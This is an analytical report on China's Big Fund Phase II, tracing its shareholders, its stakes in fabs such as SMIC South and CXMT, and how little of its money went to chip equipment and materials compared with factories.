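# China's Big Fund Phase II and its shift toward chip equipment and materials

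## What the fund is, who pays for it and what it said it would buy

Phase II of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund is a state-backed company that buys shares in Chinese chip firms. It dates from 22 October 2019 and has a registered capital (the sum its shareholders have committed to pay in) of 204.15 billion yuan, about US$29 billion at the time. It is the second of three national chip funds. Phase I began in 2014, and Phase III followed in May 2024 with US$47.5 billion (Lim, 2024, *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*). News reports often call any of the three "the Big Fund", but they are separate companies with separate money. Two of them can own shares in the same business. For example, SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020) lists Phase II's US$1.5 billion commitment to the factory company SMIC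 South beside a stake that Phase I already held.

Phase I put the largest share of its money into chip factories. Observers expected Phase II to shift toward the equipment and materials those factories use, and the main question about the fund is whether it did.

### Factories, machines and materials

A fab is a factory that builds chips layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating (the photoresist), and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the film. Other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat and test the result, and the fab repeats the cycle many times to complete a chip. All these machines are chip equipment. The market research firm TrendForce counts lithography, etching and deposition tools as the three pillars of chipmaking. Chip materials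 are what the fab uses up: wafers, photoresist, gases, chemicals, and the "targets" of very pure metal used to make some of the films.

While Phase II was taking shape, Arnold (2019) pointed out in *China Invests Money in Chip Equipment* that new factories alone do not end dependence on foreign suppliers, because the design software, machines and special materials come largely from abroad. According to figures in Ito's *The Chinese Government's Financial Support for the Semiconductor Industry*, China's share of world chip production capacity rose from 9.7% at the end of 2015 to 15.3% at the end of 2020, which put it ahead of the United States. Its share of the world market was 13% in chip materials and only 2% in chip equipment. Foreign suppliers can keep a fab from expanding by withholding new machines, or halt its production by withholding photoresist.

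The weakness was also uneven. In *一文看懂国家大基金一期布局，展望二期看点*, a note from the brokerage Guosen Securities, 欧阳 and 唐 (2019) estimated that Chinese toolmakers met 4 to 6% of domestic demand for chip equipment in 2018. They put self-sufficiency in materials at 10 to 20% for chips of 28 nanometres and older, and at almost nothing for 14 nanometres and below. Engineers label generations of chip manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The Shanghai toolmaker AMEC already had etching machines for 7-nanometre production, while the Chinese lithography machines in the same survey worked at 65 and 90 nanometres. A fab needs both, so one using AMEC's etchers at 7 nanometres would still need foreign lithography machines.

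Three Chinese chip-equipment makers ranked among the world's 20 largest by sales in 2025, up from one in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). The largest, Naura, rose from eighth to fifth. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China made gains in polishing, etching, cleaning and deposition between 2019 and 2024, but it still describes lithography as a critical constraint.

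### Phase I and its factories

The State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for developing the chip industry in June 2014, and Phase I of the fund followed that September. SEMI's *复盘国家大基金投资路线* gives the usual figures for Phase I: 138.72 billion yuan raised, 23 companies publicly backed and about 70 projects.

The usual figure for Phase I's size, 138.72 billion yuan, may be too high. It combines 98.72 billion yuan of registered capital with 40 billion yuan of preferred shares that the fund had planned to sell. 欧阳 and 唐 inferred from the fund's net assets at the end of 2018 that it had raised at most 17.1 billion yuan from those shares. They counted about 104.7 billion yuan of investments by that date, of which 47.8% went to chip manufacturing, 19.7% to design and 11.0% to packaging and testing. Chip materials received 1.4% and chip equipment 1.2%.

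A GF Securities report, *国家集成电路产业基金二期成立，回顾大基金一期投资方向* (2019), gives a different split, with 67% for manufacturing and 6% for equipment and materials together. The figures differ partly because Guosen puts 19.0% in a separate "ecosystem building" category, mostly stakes in other investment funds and a leasing company, which GF doesn't use. Excluding that category, Guosen's shares become 59% for manufacturing and 3% for equipment and materials. Some of the ecosystem money was probably meant for equipment makers, since it included a billion yuan for a Shanghai fund devoted to equipment and materials. Both breakdowns still show only a small share of Phase I going to equipment and materials.

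### Who pays for Phase II

The most detailed list of Phase II's shareholders is in the listing prospectus of CXMT, a memory-chip maker the fund has invested in. The prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, names 27 shareholders.

| Shareholder | Commitment (billion yuan) | Share of registered capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 22.5 | 11.02% |
| China Development Bank Capital | 22.0 | 10.78% |
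| China National Tobacco | 15.0 | 7.35% |
| Investment companies from Shanghai, Wuhan, Zhejiang, Chengdu and Chongqing | 15.0 each | 7.35% each |
| Beijing E-Town, a Jiangsu chip investment company, China Mobile's investment arm and Beijing Guoyi Hospital | 10.0 each | 4.90% each |
| Two Anhui partnerships | 7.5 each | 3.67% each |
| Thirteen others | 14.65 in all | 7.2% in all |

The Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder, but its share is much smaller than in Phase I, when it held 36.47%, or about 36 billion yuan. Provinces and cities made up the difference. Thirteen of the 27 shareholders are regional investment vehicles, and together they committed 121 billion yuan, about 59% of the total. In early October 2019, the Guosen analysts had relayed a different plan, with 30 billion yuan from China Development Bank Capital and 20 billion from a national insurance investment fund. China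 Development Bank Capital committed 22 billion, and the insurance fund is not on the shareholder list. Little of the money is private. Fujian San'an Group, a private company with a chipmaking business, committed 100 million yuan, or 0.05% of the total.

A city that commits 15 billion yuan may well hope the fund will invest in a large factory that brings jobs within its borders, and a maker of cleaning machines would do much less to meet that hope than a fab. The list of shareholders cannot show that such hopes influenced any decision. According to CXMT's prospectus, no single shareholder controls Phase II, although the filing classifies the fund as a state-owned shareholder.

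### From commitment to sale

The shareholders pay in their promised capital over time, and by the time of CXMT's filing they had paid 199.93 billion of the 204.15 billion yuan. A separate company, Sino IC Capital, manages the fund and is a small shareholder, with 150 million yuan. Liu (2019), in *China IC 'Big Fund' Phase II Aims Self-Sufficiency*, expected the first investments as early as November 2019. Sino IC Capital completed the fund's filing with the industry association for private funds in March 2020.

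欧阳 and 唐 counted 71 Phase I projects: 17 direct holdings in listed companies, 6 indirect ones, 22 stakes in unlisted companies and 26 stakes in other funds. The national funds usually take a minority of the shares, but they can still influence a company's decisions. Phase II owned 8.73% of CXMT before the listing and had nominated two of its eleven directors. Under a shareholders' agreement of June 2025, CXMT could not merge, split up or dissolve without Phase II's consent, a right that was to lapse once CXMT applied to list.

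Whether this counts as investment or subsidy is disputed. The Guosen analysts stressed that Phase I bought shares at fair value alongside other investors, whereas under older subsidies, as they put it, the mayor decided. Ito reports that the US government considered the national fund a subsidy and objected that China had not declared it as one to the World Trade Organization. Both descriptions can be partly right, since a fund can pay a market price for shares in a factory that no private investor would have financed on that scale.

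The phases share managers. Sino IC Capital also managed Phase I, and Wei Jun, one of Phase II's nominees on CXMT's board, has been a vice president of Phase I since 2015, of Phase II since 2019 and of Phase III since May 2025. Supervision of the funds has drawn criticism, and Lee's paper *China's Big Fund 3.0* lists corruption scandals and poor investment choices among the pitfalls of the second phase. Because the phases share managers, a scandal around one manager is weak evidence that anyone misused Phase II's money in particular. Establishing that would require knowing which fund paid for the deal in question.

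The last stage is selling the investments, but Phase II's entry in the CXMT prospectus gives no deadline for investing or selling, so Phase I is the best guide to how long the cycle may last. Phase I had largely finished investing by the end of 2018, a little over four years after it began. A year later, its shares in listed companies showed a paper gain of 39.3 billion yuan on 31.3 billion invested, according to the brokerage report *大基金一期投资硕果累累，二期蓄势待发* (2019). AMEC, which makes etching machines, had the biggest percentage gain.

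Phase I was still selling shares in 2026, including part of its stake in National Silicon Industry Group, which makes silicon wafers, a chip material. It bought 35% of the company in November 2015 for an estimated 700 million yuan, and held 15.49% by the end of March 2026. *刚减完3%又出手！大基金再抛沪硅产业2%减持计划* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Phase I then sold shares equal to 3% of the company between 6 May and 4 June. On 7 July it announced a plan to sell up to 2% more, which would leave it with about 10.49%. The headline calls the seller "the Big Fund", but the shares were Phase I's, so the sales don't show Phase II retreating from chip materials. 金融界 described them as routine for a fund that is supposed to leave mature businesses and put the money into weaker links of the industry. That is plausible for an investment more than ten years old, though Phase I itself cited only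 its own operating needs.

### What the managers said they would buy

The political cue came in May 2018, when Xi Jinping told an assembly of scientists and engineers to put effort into "key areas where we are facing bottlenecks". He was speaking about technology in general. Ito recounts that the Science Ministry's newspaper was more specific in a series of articles on 35 "chokepoint" technologies, including lithography machines, photoresist and metal targets.

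By the summer of 2019, the press was linking this concern to Phase II. South China Morning Post's *China completes second round of US$29 billion Big Fund* reported that fundraising was complete and that new investment would probably lean toward chip design, advanced materials and equipment. Its source was a China Securities Journal report based on unnamed sources.

The statement people usually have in mind came on 3 September 2019, at an industry conference on chip components. The Guosen note of 8 October reproduces a long passage of it second-hand, in Chinese, and attributes it in one place to the fund's president and in another to its manager. According to the note, the speaker promised that Phase II would give sustained, intensive support to companies already in the portfolio that made etching machines or thin-film, test and cleaning equipment, so that the leading firms could grow and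 offer complete sets of tools. The speaker also promised that the fund would fill gaps by investing faster in lithography machines, polishing machines and key components.

CDRinfo's *China’s Second Chip-focused ‘Big Fund’ Raises $29 billion, Aims at Self-Sufficiency* gave English readers a shorter version, saying that Phase II "will focus on etching machines and film, test and cleaning equipment", though it added that the exact focus was unclear. It leaves out that Phase I had already invested in these four kinds of equipment, so the first promise was to continue that investment. It also omits lithography, where China was furthest behind, which the second promise included among the gaps.

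Chip materials had a smaller part in the speech than Phase II's later reputation suggests. They came up under a separate aim of building a Chinese supply chain in which each link, "especially" the makers of domestic equipment and materials, worked closely with its users. The conclusion that Phase II "may" tilt toward equipment and materials came from the Guosen analysts. Later summaries omit this caution. TrendForce, for example, describes the second phase as having "a further focus on equipment and materials".

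The September statement is fairly good evidence of intent, because it came from someone who spoke for the fund, named types of machine and matched the gaps in Chinese supply. It is a much weaker guide to where the 204 billion yuan would go. The passage gives no amounts or percentages and does not promise to stop funding fabs. The aim of tying suppliers to their users is even a reason to keep funding them, since fabs are the users of chip equipment and a new Chinese fab might buy Chinese machines. By Guosen's count, Phase I had put 2.6% of its money directly into equipment and materials. Phase II could have tripled that share and kept every promise in the speech with more than nine-tenths of its capital left for everything else.

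## Company filings on the stakes in chip factories and memory makers

Seven months after its registration, Phase II agreed to invest US$1.5 billion in SMIC South, a Shanghai company that owns a chip factory. SMIC South is a subsidiary of SMIC, China's largest foundry (a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs). Because Phase I was a large shareholder in SMIC, Hong Kong's listing rules required SMIC to put the deal to a vote of its other shareholders. SMIC's June 2020 circular to them gives the price, the voting rights and the planned output, so SMIC South is the best-documented example of how Phase II invests in a factory.

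### SMIC South

SMIC South is a joint-venture fab, a separate company that SMIC owns with outside investors, mostly state funds. The 2020 deal raised its registered capital from US$3.5 billion to US$6.5 billion. Phase II supplied half of the new money, and SMIC and a Shanghai city fund supplied a quarter each. Phase I gave up its right to buy more.

| Shareholder | Before the 2020 deal | After the 2020 deal | After the December 2025 deal |
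|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 50.1% | 38.515% | 41.561% |
| Phase I | 27.04% | 14.562% | 9.392% |
| Phase II | none | 23.077% | 14.885% |
| Phase III | none | none | 8.361% |
| Shanghai funds and companies | 22.86% | 23.846% | 25.8% |

Although SMIC's share fell well below half, it kept the right to appoint four of the seven directors, and it runs the factory day to day. Phase II appoints one director, who has little influence over ordinary business but can block decisions that need the consent of all seven, including changing the registered capital and admitting new investors. Phase II cannot use its vote to make the factory buy Chinese machines.

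The planned investment was US$9.059 billion. The shareholders' US$6.5 billion covered about 72% of it, and SMIC South was to borrow the other US$2.559 billion from banks, other institutions or the shareholders themselves. Phase II's commitment supported a project six times its size. In 2020 the fab could process 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometres. SMIC wanted to reach 15,000 by the end of that year and later 35,000, at 14 nanometres and below, if demand allowed. The investment was a bet on a factory that had barely started, with 2019 sales of about US$9 million and a loss of US$93.8 million.

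SMIC South's directors and managers based their estimate of the capital the company needed on the cost of production equipment, supplies and the cleanroom, so much of Phase II's money for the fab was likely to go to equipment makers. SMIC South had to get its lithography machines from abroad because Chinese ones were still far from being able to make 14-nanometre chips.

On 29 December 2025, SMIC South's owners and three new investors agreed to put in another US$7.778 billion in cash, with 40% due within days and the rest by the end of 2026. According to SMIC's announcement, the aim was to reduce the factory company's debt ratio. Phase II contributed nothing, although the 2020 agreement entitled it to contribute to any new capital in proportion to its holding. Its stake fell to 14.885%, but it kept its right to nominate a director.

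Phase II would have had to pay about US$1.795 billion to keep its 23.077% share. Phase III, one of the new investors, committed US$1.832 billion. The similar amounts suggest that Phase III took Phase II's place in the round, though SMIC didn't describe it that way in its announcement. The combined share of the three national funds fell from 37.6% to 32.6%, even with Phase III's investment.

The buyers paid about US$2.17 for each dollar of registered capital. At that price, Phase II's US$1.5 billion stake was worth about US$3.26 billion, a paper gain of about US$1.76 billion in five years. The factory had improved, earning a profit of 3.93 billion yuan in 2024. But SMIC, the national funds and Shanghai's investment vehicles negotiated the price among themselves, and an independent buyer might have offered less.

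SMIC's announcement lists no banks as parties to the agreement, although TrendForce reported that six large state banks joined the round alongside Phase III. The announcement lists five of the six as shareholders of Phase III, which probably caused the confusion.

### The SMIC North shares belong to Phase I

On the same day, SMIC settled the price of a second deal, in which it bought 49% of SMIC North, a factory company in Beijing, with 40.6 billion yuan of new SMIC shares. Phase I was the largest of the five sellers, which did not include Phase II, according to SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction Regarding the Acquisition of the 49% Equity* (2026). Phase I was due 357 million shares, worth 26.5 billion yuan at the agreed price of 74.20 yuan each.

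The swap was complete by 23 June 2026. SMIC's notice that month shows that Phase I and its Hong Kong subsidiary then held 6.80% of SMIC, up from 2.92%. When the parties first signed in September 2025, the agreed price was 35% below the market price. At SMIC's Shanghai closing price of 163.58 yuan on 13 July 2026, the shares Phase I received were worth about 58.5 billion yuan. Phase I's paper gain is one of the largest any of the national funds has made, and Phase II has no share in it.

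### The other joint-venture fabs

Phase II went on to buy into at least four more joint-venture fabs. All four make mature chips, meaning 28 nanometres and above.

| Fab | Phase II's commitment | Phase II's share | Other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, Beijing (December 2020) | US$1.2245 billion of US$5 billion | 24.49% | SMIC 51%, Beijing E-Town 24.51% |
| SMIC, Shenzhen (planned in 2021) | Part of a US$2.35 billion project | At most about 22% | SMIC 55%, a Shenzhen city fund 23% |
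| SMIC, Lingang in Shanghai (November 2021) | About US$0.92 billion of US$5.5 billion | 16.77% | SMIC 66.45%, Hailinwei 16.78% |
| Hua Hong, Wuxi (2023) | US$1.166 billion of US$4.02 billion | 29% | Hua Hong and a local state investor |

The Beijing terms come from an SMIC announcement that the metals-market news service SMM summarised in *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment* (2020). Yicai Global's *SMIC to Build USD2.4 Billion Chip Plant With Shenzhen's Gov't* describes the Beijing plant as a US$7.6 billion project for 28-nanometre chips. In Shenzhen, SMIC aimed for 40,000 wafers a month, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. The original Shenzhen plan left room for the city's fund and one other investor, and Phase II became that investor.

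Lingang is the largest of SMIC's three mature projects, with a planned 100,000 wafers a month and a total investment of about US$8.87 billion, according to Evertiq's *SMIC adds USD 8.9 billion investment in Shanghai*. SMIC initially promised to own at least 51%. SMM's *SMIC Joins Hands with State-Owned Companies to Expand Production Capacity* (2021) shows that SMIC was taking 66.45% by the time Phase II signed, which left only about a third of the capital to Phase II and its partner Hailinwei.

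Excluding Shenzhen, Phase II committed about US$4.8 billion to SMIC South and these joint ventures, and more than two-thirds of that went to mature chips. By Guosen's estimates, Chinese materials makers had more to offer to mature fabs than to a 14-nanometre fab like SMIC South, which made the mature fabs more promising customers. Even a mature fab would have struggled to buy everything from Chinese suppliers, since Chinese lithography machines had not yet reached 28 nanometres in 2019.

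### Three stakes in CXMT's business

Phase II also owns parts of China's two main memory makers. YMTC, in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Phase II invested in YMTC through a capital increase in 2023 and reportedly held 11.38% when the company applied in August 2026 to list its shares. CXMT, in Hefei, makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and ranks fourth in the world by DRAM capacity. Its listing papers describe Phase II's investment in some detail.

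Phase II held 8.73% of CXMT before its July 2026 listing and also has direct stakes in two CXMT subsidiaries that run factories. CXMT's draft prospectus lists these stakes as 26.99% of ChangXin Xinqiao, in Hefei, and 24.67% of the group's Beijing company.

Phase II probably paid more for its direct stakes than for its stake in the parent. In October 2023 it paid about 14.5 billion yuan for 33.14% of ChangXin Xinqiao. It now holds 26.99%, which corresponds to 14.56 billion yuan of registered capital, almost exactly what it paid. Its percentage therefore seems to have fallen because other investors added money, not because Phase II sold any of its stake. The Beijing stake corresponds to another 12.5 billion yuan of registered capital, though Phase II may have paid more or less than that.

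Voting works differently in these two companies than at SMIC South. CXMT owns only 31.72% of the Beijing company, but the investment firm Beijing E-Town and two other local companies have agreed to vote with it, which gives CXMT control. A similar pact with Hefei investors gives CXMT control of ChangXin Xinqiao. Phase II is a large investor in both factories but belongs to neither pact, and CXMT can outvote it on any matter that a simple majority decides.

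The stakes overlap because the parent owns part of each subsidiary. Phase II owns 24.67% of the Beijing company directly and about 2.8% indirectly, through its share of the parent. The 8.73%, 26.99% and 24.67% stakes can't be added together because they are shares of different companies. The listing set a market price only for the parent.

In early 2022, Phase II and Anhui province's investment company held equal stakes in the parent, CXMT. In March 2023, in an unusual transaction, CXMT turned part of its reserves into new capital, for which nobody paid. Most of it went to Hefei Jixin, which 姚 (2026), in *谁在重仓中国DRAM龙头*, describes as mainly a vehicle for CXMT's managers and staff. The rest, about 496 million units, went to Phase II, whose share stayed at 9.80% while the Anhui company's fell from 9.80% to 8.88%. It looks as though Phase II had negotiated protection against dilution that the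 province had not. The protection did not extend to later rounds, in which new investors reduced Phase II's share to 9.10% and then to 8.73%.

### The paper gain and the price of memory

CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, after an offering at 8.66 yuan a share. Phase II's 5.256 billion shares were worth 45.5 billion yuan at that price. The new shares reduced its stake to about 7.86%, not counting any extra shares sold under the underwriters' option.

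Phase II bought its stake in the parent before 2022. The next outside investors paid about 2.22 yuan per unit of capital in February 2022. At that price, Phase II's original units would have cost 10.6 billion yuan, but it probably paid less because it invested earlier, when the company was less proven. If so, its paper gain at the issue price was at least 35 billion yuan. Phase II cannot sell its shares soon, because CXMT's existing shareholders must keep theirs for 12 or 36 months after the listing.

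The timing of that gain suggests that much of it came from something other than the fund's skill in choosing investments. In June 2025, Alibaba's cloud company paid 2.63 yuan a share for new CXMT stock, and at that price Phase II's shares were worth 13.8 billion yuan. Thirteen months later they were worth more than three times as much, although Phase II had put no new money into the parent in between. Some of the rise is the usual premium for listed shares, and much of the rest probably reflects memory prices.

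According to CXMT's listing notice, the market price of DRAM fell to US$1.78 a gigabyte in the first half of 2023, compared with a high of US$7.89 in the decade to 2025. CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023. The selling prices of its main products rose by 55% in 2024 and another 34% in 2025. Its loss shrank to 7.1 billion yuan in 2024, and it made a profit of 1.9 billion yuan in 2025. The company credits larger-scale production and better management as well as the market. From the second half of 2025, demand from AI data centres helped create a worldwide shortage of DRAM, which also benefited the foreign makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They had no help from China's national funds, which is a good reason to attribute much of CXMT's recovery to the shortage.

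Phase II's contribution is easier to see in CXMT's factories than in its profits. CXMT's fixed assets grew from 84.5 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 183 billion at the end of 2025, and Phase II paid for part of that expansion while the company was still losing money. Without those factories, CXMT would have had far less to sell when prices rose. But other state investors also funded CXMT, and on a larger scale. By 姚's count, entities linked to the city of Hefei held more than 35% of CXMT before the listing, about four times Phase II's share, and the city had backed the company since 2016. CXMT might well have grown without Phase II, though perhaps more slowly.

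The issue price was 309 times CXMT's 2025 earnings, so it also depended on expectations of future growth. CXMT warned investors that the steep rises in memory prices could not continue and that its strong results for the first half of 2026 might not last. If memory prices fell again, Phase II could lose much of its paper gain even if the factories it had funded were unchanged.

### Why Phase II made these investments

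SMIC told its shareholders it wanted the national funds to invest in SMIC South because they would speed up the introduction of advanced manufacturing and save SMIC from spending a large amount of its own cash. Phase II's reasons for investing are harder to find. In its circular, SMIC said only that existing shareholders of Phase I and of Shanghai's first chip fund introduced the new investors, and that talks began in March 2020. Eleven of Phase II's shareholders also owned part of Phase I at the time, so this could mean anything from a routine introduction to an instruction from a ministry.

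The circular describes Phase II as investing "primarily in integrated circuit chip manufacturing" and lists equipment and materials last. It describes Phase I in the same words, and SMIC used them again for all three funds in December 2025. The phrase is probably standard text that nobody at Phase II considered carefully. Still, the fund's managers had spoken of etching and cleaning machines in September 2019, and eight months later the fund let a partner's filing describe it as mainly an investor in factories.

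Local interests are one possible explanation. Beijing E-Town committed 10 billion yuan to Phase II and is also its partner in SMIC's Beijing fab and CXMT's Beijing company, where Phase II's two stakes total roughly 20 billion yuan. In Anhui, two partnerships committed a combined 15 billion yuan, and Phase II put nearly as much into ChangXin Xinqiao alone. These investments are consistent with regional shareholders wanting their money back in the form of local factories, but also with Phase II simply backing the country's leading chipmakers, since SMIC and CXMT were already building in those places.

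The filings are no better at revealing informal direction. Huang Dengshan, a non-executive director of SMIC and a vice president of all three national funds, abstained when SMIC's board voted on the December 2025 round. His abstention is on record because stock-exchange rules treat the funds as related to SMIC, but those rules do not cover what officials, fund managers and chipmakers may have agreed before the proposal reached the board.

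## Portfolio counts and the share that went to equipment and materials

In July 2021, Phase II, registered 21 months earlier, paid nearly 2.5 billion yuan for 24.44 million new shares in AMEC, which makes etching machines. TrendForce's *An Overview of IC Design and Equipment Suppliers* (2021) calls this Phase II's first investment in a chip-equipment supplier. By the same article's figures, Phase II had already invested more than ten times as much in fabs.

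The article also gives 8.207 billion yuan for the AMEC deal, which would mean about 336 yuan a share. SMM's *Project Planning for Phase II of the large Fund 1* supports the lower sum, and the 8.207 billion yuan is probably the total AMEC raised from all buyers.

### Silicon wafers received the most

Only five of Phase II's equipment and materials investments have a known or calculable size. Together they come to about 8.2 billion yuan.

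| Company | Product | Date | Billion yuan | Phase II's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMEC | Etching machines | July 2021 | 2.5 | Fifth-largest holder |
| National Silicon Industry Group | Silicon wafers | February 2022 | 1.5 | 2.62% |
| Xinsheng Jingke | Silicon wafers | Founded June 2022 | 2.5 | 43.86% |
| Hubei Jingrui | Chip chemicals | March 2023 | 0.16 | Not reported |
| Taiyuan Jinke | Silicon wafers | July 2024 | 1.5 | 27.27% |

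Two-thirds of this money went to National Silicon, whose shares Phase I was selling in 2026, and two companies it controls, Xinsheng Jingke and Taiyuan Jinke. Phase II's disclosure, *简式权益变动报告书* (2025), shows that it held 72.01 million National Silicon shares. National Silicon sold shares at 20.83 yuan each in February 2022, according to its notice of that May. At that price, the holding would have cost almost exactly 1.5 billion yuan, so Phase II very probably bought all of it in that sale. The 2.5 billion yuan for Xinsheng Jingke is Phase II's part of the registered capital, and it may have paid a different amount.

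Taiyuan Jinke is the newest of the three. TrendForce's *China“Big Fund” Phase II Invested in a Fab* (2024) reports that the company's factory was to grow enough silicon crystal for 600,000 wafers a month and to slice and polish 200,000. The wafers are 300 millimetres across, the size most large new fabs use.

In May 2025, Phase II agreed to exchange its stake in Xinsheng Jingke for new shares in the company's parent, National Silicon. The deal valued the stake at 3.407 billion yuan and priced the new shares at 15.01 yuan each, 28% less than Phase II had apparently paid for National Silicon shares in 2022. It would raise Phase II's direct holding in National Silicon to 9.36%. The exchange involved no new money, but it could be miscounted as another investment in materials.

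The 160 million yuan figure for Hubei Jingrui may be too high, because TrendForce's wording is unclear about whether Phase II paid all of it or shared the cost with other investors.

Many other deals have no published amount:

- **Photoresist:** SMM describes Ningbo Nanda Optoelectronics, which Phase II agreed to back in July 2021, as its first materials company. Chinese firms then met about 20% of domestic demand for the simplest photoresists and less than 5% for KrF, a more demanding type.
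- **Other materials:** Phase II held 6.94% of the chemicals maker Sinophorus in May 2025. It also invested in the gas supplier Guanggang and the ceramics developer Genori.
- **Equipment:** Phase II owned a third of Changchuan Intelligent Manufacturing, part of a group that makes chip-testing machines, according to National Silicon's acquisition report of May 2025. TrendForce names another equipment company, SMIF, among the investments of early 2024. Phase II also backed Nanjing ZhongAn Semiconductor Equipment in January 2025, as DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* records.
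- **Design software:** TrendForce's 2024 list includes Amedac and Nine Cube, whose programs engineers use to design chips.

TrendForce's 2021 article lists Naura, the cleaning-machine maker ACM Research and the deposition-machine maker Piotech as companies that Phase I had funded. TrendForce expected Phase II to support them too, but that forecast should not be counted among Phase II's deals.

### What the published tallies miss

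| Date | Who counted | Investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2021 | TrendForce | 12 companies | 36.6 billion yuan |
| Late July 2021 | SMM | 13 projects | Over 30 billion yuan |
| End of January 2022 | Ito | 21 companies held directly | Not given |
| November 2023 | TrendForce | Nearly 40 companies | Over 55 billion yuan |

Fabs had received 78.2% of TrendForce's July 2021 total, chip design 11.6%, equipment 7.7%, and packaging and testing 2.6%. Nearly all of the equipment share came from the AMEC purchase, which was announced three days before the cut-off, so the same count a week earlier would have put equipment close to zero.

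The last tally, in TrendForce's *With two October Investments, Big Fund Phase II Commits Nearly 19 Billion* (2023), looks far too low. By then Phase II had committed at least 54 billion yuan to nine companies: seven fabs, AMEC and National Silicon. The tally would leave about a billion yuan for some thirty others, including CXMT's parent company. The fund's accounts, reproduced in National Silicon's report, also suggest a higher total, with a net 37.5 billion yuan going into investments in 2023 alone, though this may include short-term placements of spare cash.

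Other numbers in the article are too high. The "nearly 19 billion" in its title is the sum of 14.5 billion yuan for CXMT's factory company, ChangXin Xinqiao, and the 4.4 billion that JCET's car-chip subsidiary raised from all its investors. Phase II was to hold only 18% of the JCET subsidiary, or about 0.86 billion yuan of its capital, so Phase II probably spent closer to 15.4 billion on the two October deals.

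The article also says Phase II could buy up to 30 billion yuan of shares in Hua Hong's Shanghai listing, but the entire sale was 407.75 million shares at 52 yuan each, or 21.2 billion yuan, according to Hua Hong's listing notice (华虹半导体, 2023). The intended figure may have been 3 billion yuan.

### A minimum for the fabs

No tally is reliable, so adding up individual fab deals gives a better idea of the balance. The sum below converts dollars at 6.3 yuan, close to the yuan's strongest rate since Phase II began, which makes it a low estimate.

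| Fab company | Phase II's commitment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| SMIC South, SMIC's Beijing and Lingang fabs, and Hua Hong's Wuxi fab (US$4.81 billion) | 30.3 |
| ChangXin Xinqiao | 14.5 |
| Runpeng | 3.75 |
| XLMEC, Chongqing | 2.155 |
| Runxi, Chongqing | 1.65 |
| Total | 52.4 |

At about 7.13 yuan to the dollar, the rate TrendForce used for the SMIC South deal, the total would be 56.4 billion yuan. Either way, it leaves out SMIC's Shenzhen fab, Hangzhou Fuxin (31.2% owned by Phase II), and Phase II's stakes in YMTC, CXMT's parent company and CXMT's Beijing company (12.5 billion yuan of registered capital).

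The 8.2 billion yuan for equipment and materials is 13.5% of the two sums combined, or 11% if the Beijing stake is counted at its registered capital. Both sums omit some deals. The missing fab and memory deals are probably much larger than the missing supplier deals, so the true share may well be lower. AMEC, the only toolmaker in the equipment and materials sum, received the equivalent of 1.2% of Phase II's registered capital.

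The table also contradicts the common claim that Phase II's largest deal was the US$1.5 billion, or about 10.7 billion yuan, for SMIC. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) repeats a report making this claim, although TrendForce had reported the larger deal, 14.5 billion yuan for ChangXin Xinqiao, almost three years earlier. The claim may have been true before October 2023 and remained in later summaries.

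### Why deal counts show a bigger shift

The deals described so far include twelve makers of equipment and materials and fifteen fabs or chipmakers that run fabs. The suppliers make up 44% of these companies by number but 11 to 13.5% by money.

The gap exists mostly because fabs are expensive. Phase II's stake in ChangXin Xinqiao cost almost six times as much as its AMEC shares, and about 90 times the sum reported for Hubei Jingrui. A fund could back every promising Chinese toolmaker and still spend most of its money on fabs. The yuan figures therefore understate how much attention Phase II gave to suppliers, while counting deals gives a small chemicals investment the same weight as a memory fab.

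Counts also depend on what the counter includes. TrendForce reported in 2024 that Phase II gave priority to equipment and materials, but only two of the eight recent investments it listed, SMIF and Genori, fit that description. Including the two design-software firms brings the total to four. Indirect holdings make counting harder. Sayari, a corporate-data company, found that the first national fund held 74 companies directly and 762 through one intermediary.

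Phase II owned about 44% of Xinsheng Jingke and a third of Changchuan Intelligent Manufacturing, larger shares than it took in any of the SMIC fabs. Its money probably mattered a lot to those two companies, even though the sums were small for the fund. The tilt toward equipment and materials is weaker among listed companies. In May 2025, Phase II held at least 5% of four listed companies besides National Silicon. Sinophorus makes materials, the other three sell chips or memory products, and none makes equipment.

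Fabs also pass much of their money on to equipment makers. A 2024 note by CITIC Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimates that about 80% of a fab's capital spending goes to equipment. If the fabs in the table spent Phase II's 52.4 billion yuan in that proportion, about 42 billion went to equipment. Chinese equipment makers would need to win roughly a fifth of those orders to receive as much as Phase II invested directly in suppliers. They met 4 to 6% of domestic demand in 2018, and at that share they would receive only about 2 billion yuan.

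Orders help toolmakers in a different way from investments, however. A toolmaker has to spend most of a machine's price on building it, but can use new capital for research or a factory. An order from a working fab also lets the toolmaker test and improve its machine in production, which capital alone does not. Phase II's investments in fabs could therefore help Chinese suppliers, but only where the fabs chose Chinese machines. Counting all fab spending as support for domestic equipment would wrongly include purchases from foreign companies.

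### Phase I and Phase III

CITIC's note also compares the first two funds.

| Segment | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 63% | 70% |
| Equipment and materials | 7% | About 10% |
| Design | 20% | About 10% |
| Packaging and testing | 10% | Lower than in Phase I |

The English version doesn't name Phase II beside the second set of figures, but they almost certainly describe that fund, since Phase III was only days old. In these figures, the share for equipment and materials is close to the share from the individual deals.

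By these figures, equipment and materials gained share, but manufacturing gained more, and design and packaging lost share to both. On this evidence, fabs became slightly more dominant, although the turn toward suppliers was supposed to make them less so.

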